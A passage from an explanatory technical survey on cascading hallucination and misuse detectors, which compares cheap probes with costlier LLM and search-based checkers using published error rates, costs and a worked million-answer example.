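- If *t*₁ < *s* < *t*₂, the expensive checker decides.
- If *s* ≥ *t*₂, the monitor flags the case.

Kramár and colleagues used this rule to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. A probe that passed uncertain requests to Gemini 2.5 Flash made fewer errors than Flash alone, at about a fiftieth of the cost. Their error measure gave the most weight to false alarms on ordinary requests.

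A cascade can outperform the better of its two detectors because they fail on different inputs. Flash wrongly flagged 14% of harmless questions about security, compared with 7% for the probe. It missed 21% of attacks that a model had rewritten to disguise them, compared with 42% for the probe. Beyond a certain point, passing more cases to Flash made the results worse.

The margins of error overlap widely, so it is safer to conclude that the cascade roughly matched Flash at a small fraction of the cost. The test also measured how well they detected misuse, not falsehoods. A language model can often recognize a request for an attack by rereading it, but it can't tell that 1931 is the wrong year without knowing the right one or finding evidence.

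Some claim pipelines have their own cascade. EAVer searches only for groups of claims on which its confidence is low. When Zheng and colleagues removed this rule, searches on FaStFact-Bench rose from 4.10 to 7.65 per answer, while Macro-F1 fell from 74.1% to 72.2%. *ElementCheck* reports that FastFact also uses the model's confidence to avoid unnecessary searches.

Cascades do not always work better than simpler combinations. Rathmayr and colleagues tried sending responses with uncertain LettuceDetect scores to the probe, but found that averaging the two scores for every response worked better. In their cascade, the probe's score replaced LettuceDetect's, so the information in the earlier score was lost. But averaging requires running both detectors on every response, which is practical when a check takes 81 milliseconds per response and much less so when it takes 15 searches.

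### Requiring both detectors to agree

In a stricter kind of cascade, the expensive checker reviews every flag and can only confirm or dismiss it. *MAM-AI* (2026), which describes a medical assistant for nurses and midwives in Zanzibar, used this design to audit 2,989 answers. Lynx, a 70-billion-parameter detector, caught almost every hallucination, but only 36% to 57% of its flags were correct, depending on the version of the assistant. GPT-5 then reviewed each flagged answer and dismissed the flags that Lynx had raised for refusals and omissions.

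A second check also dismisses some correct flags. In *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (2026), people judged 284 of a verifier's flags to be correct and 235 to be wrong. A second model confirmed 234 of the correct flags and 113 of the wrong ones. Requiring both models to agree would raise the share of correct flags from 55% to 67%, but lose 18% of the hallucinations that the verifier caught. The second check cost about 0.7 cents per claim.

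Flagging a case when either detector flags it catches more falsehoods but also raises more false alarms. *The Hallucination Snowball* (2026) planted 346 hallucinations in the work of a chain of AI agents. At the start of the chain, GPT-4o caught 72.0% of them and a check based on retrieved evidence caught 91.9%. At least one of the two caught 97.7%, so both caught the same 66.2%. After three more agents had reworked the text, at least one check caught 76.3% and both caught 41.7%. The results don't include false positive rates.

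### A million answers

Suppose a company wants to check a million answers. Running VeriFastScore on all of them would take about 15.6 million searches. If a probe selects 10% of the answers for checking, the number falls to 1.56 million. Only the selected answers are then delayed, by about 23 seconds each.

The drawback is lower recall. If the probe selects 70% of the answers with a falsehood and the pipeline catches 60% of those, the cascade finds 0.70 × 0.60 = 42%, or 4,200 answers, compared with 6,000 for the pipeline alone. This assumes that the pipeline is equally good at catching falsehoods in answers the probe selects and in answers it misses. Without that assumption, the cascade could find between 30% and 60%, depending on how much the two detectors overlap.

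The cascade also raises fewer false alarms than the pipeline alone. If the pipeline wrongly flags 10% of the answers with no falsehood, it would raise 99,000 false alarms on its own, and only 6% of its flags would be correct. In the cascade, it would check only 93,000 of the answers with no falsehood and raise 9,300 false alarms, so 31% of its flags would be correct.

A more efficient pipeline may be a better way to save searches. EAVer could check all million answers with 3.14 million searches, only twice as many as the cascade, and no probe would screen out answers that contain falsehoods. Putting a probe in front of EAVer would reduce the number to about 314,000, with the same loss of recall as before.

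The falsehoods that the cascade misses also depend on what the probe detects. With a lie probe, version A of Alder's biography would never reach the pipeline, because its wrong date is an honest mistake. Version B would reach it if the probe worked as intended, and the pipeline could then identify claim 12 as false, which the probe can't do. A company that wants to catch both versions has to use a probe for factual errors or run the pipeline on every answer.

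### Stopping in the middle of an answer

A token-level probe can also be used to stop an answer before it is finished. Obeso and colleagues tested this on short factual questions, using a system that abandoned an answer as soon as any token scored above 0.5. This reduced both the share of questions answered and the error rate among those answers. *Hallucination Across the Reasoning Lifecycle* calls these measures coverage and selective risk.

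The published rates for the five models show how many wrong and correct answers the rule removed.

| Model | Wrong answers removed | Correct answers removed |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 83% | 55% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 86% | 46% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 80% | 48% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 87% | 61% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 87% | 71% |

The rule would probably do more harm in long answers, where one high score can cut off a mostly true text. If it stopped version A of the biography at the wrong year, the reader would lose 19 true claims because of one error. A whole-passage probe or a claim pipeline could check the complete answer, but if the system shows text as the model writes it, the reader may see the error before the check finishes.

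Instead of stopping, a system could look up only the flagged entities. Suppose an answer has 20 entities, 2 of them false. At the recall and false positive rate given above, the LoRA probe would flag on average about 1.4 of the false entities and 1.8 of the true ones. With one search per flag, that is about three searches per answer, roughly as many as EAVer uses. The lookups could also start while the model was still writing. None of the studies above tested this combination, and it would still miss the 28% of false entities that the probe doesn't flag, as well as errors that involve no false entity.
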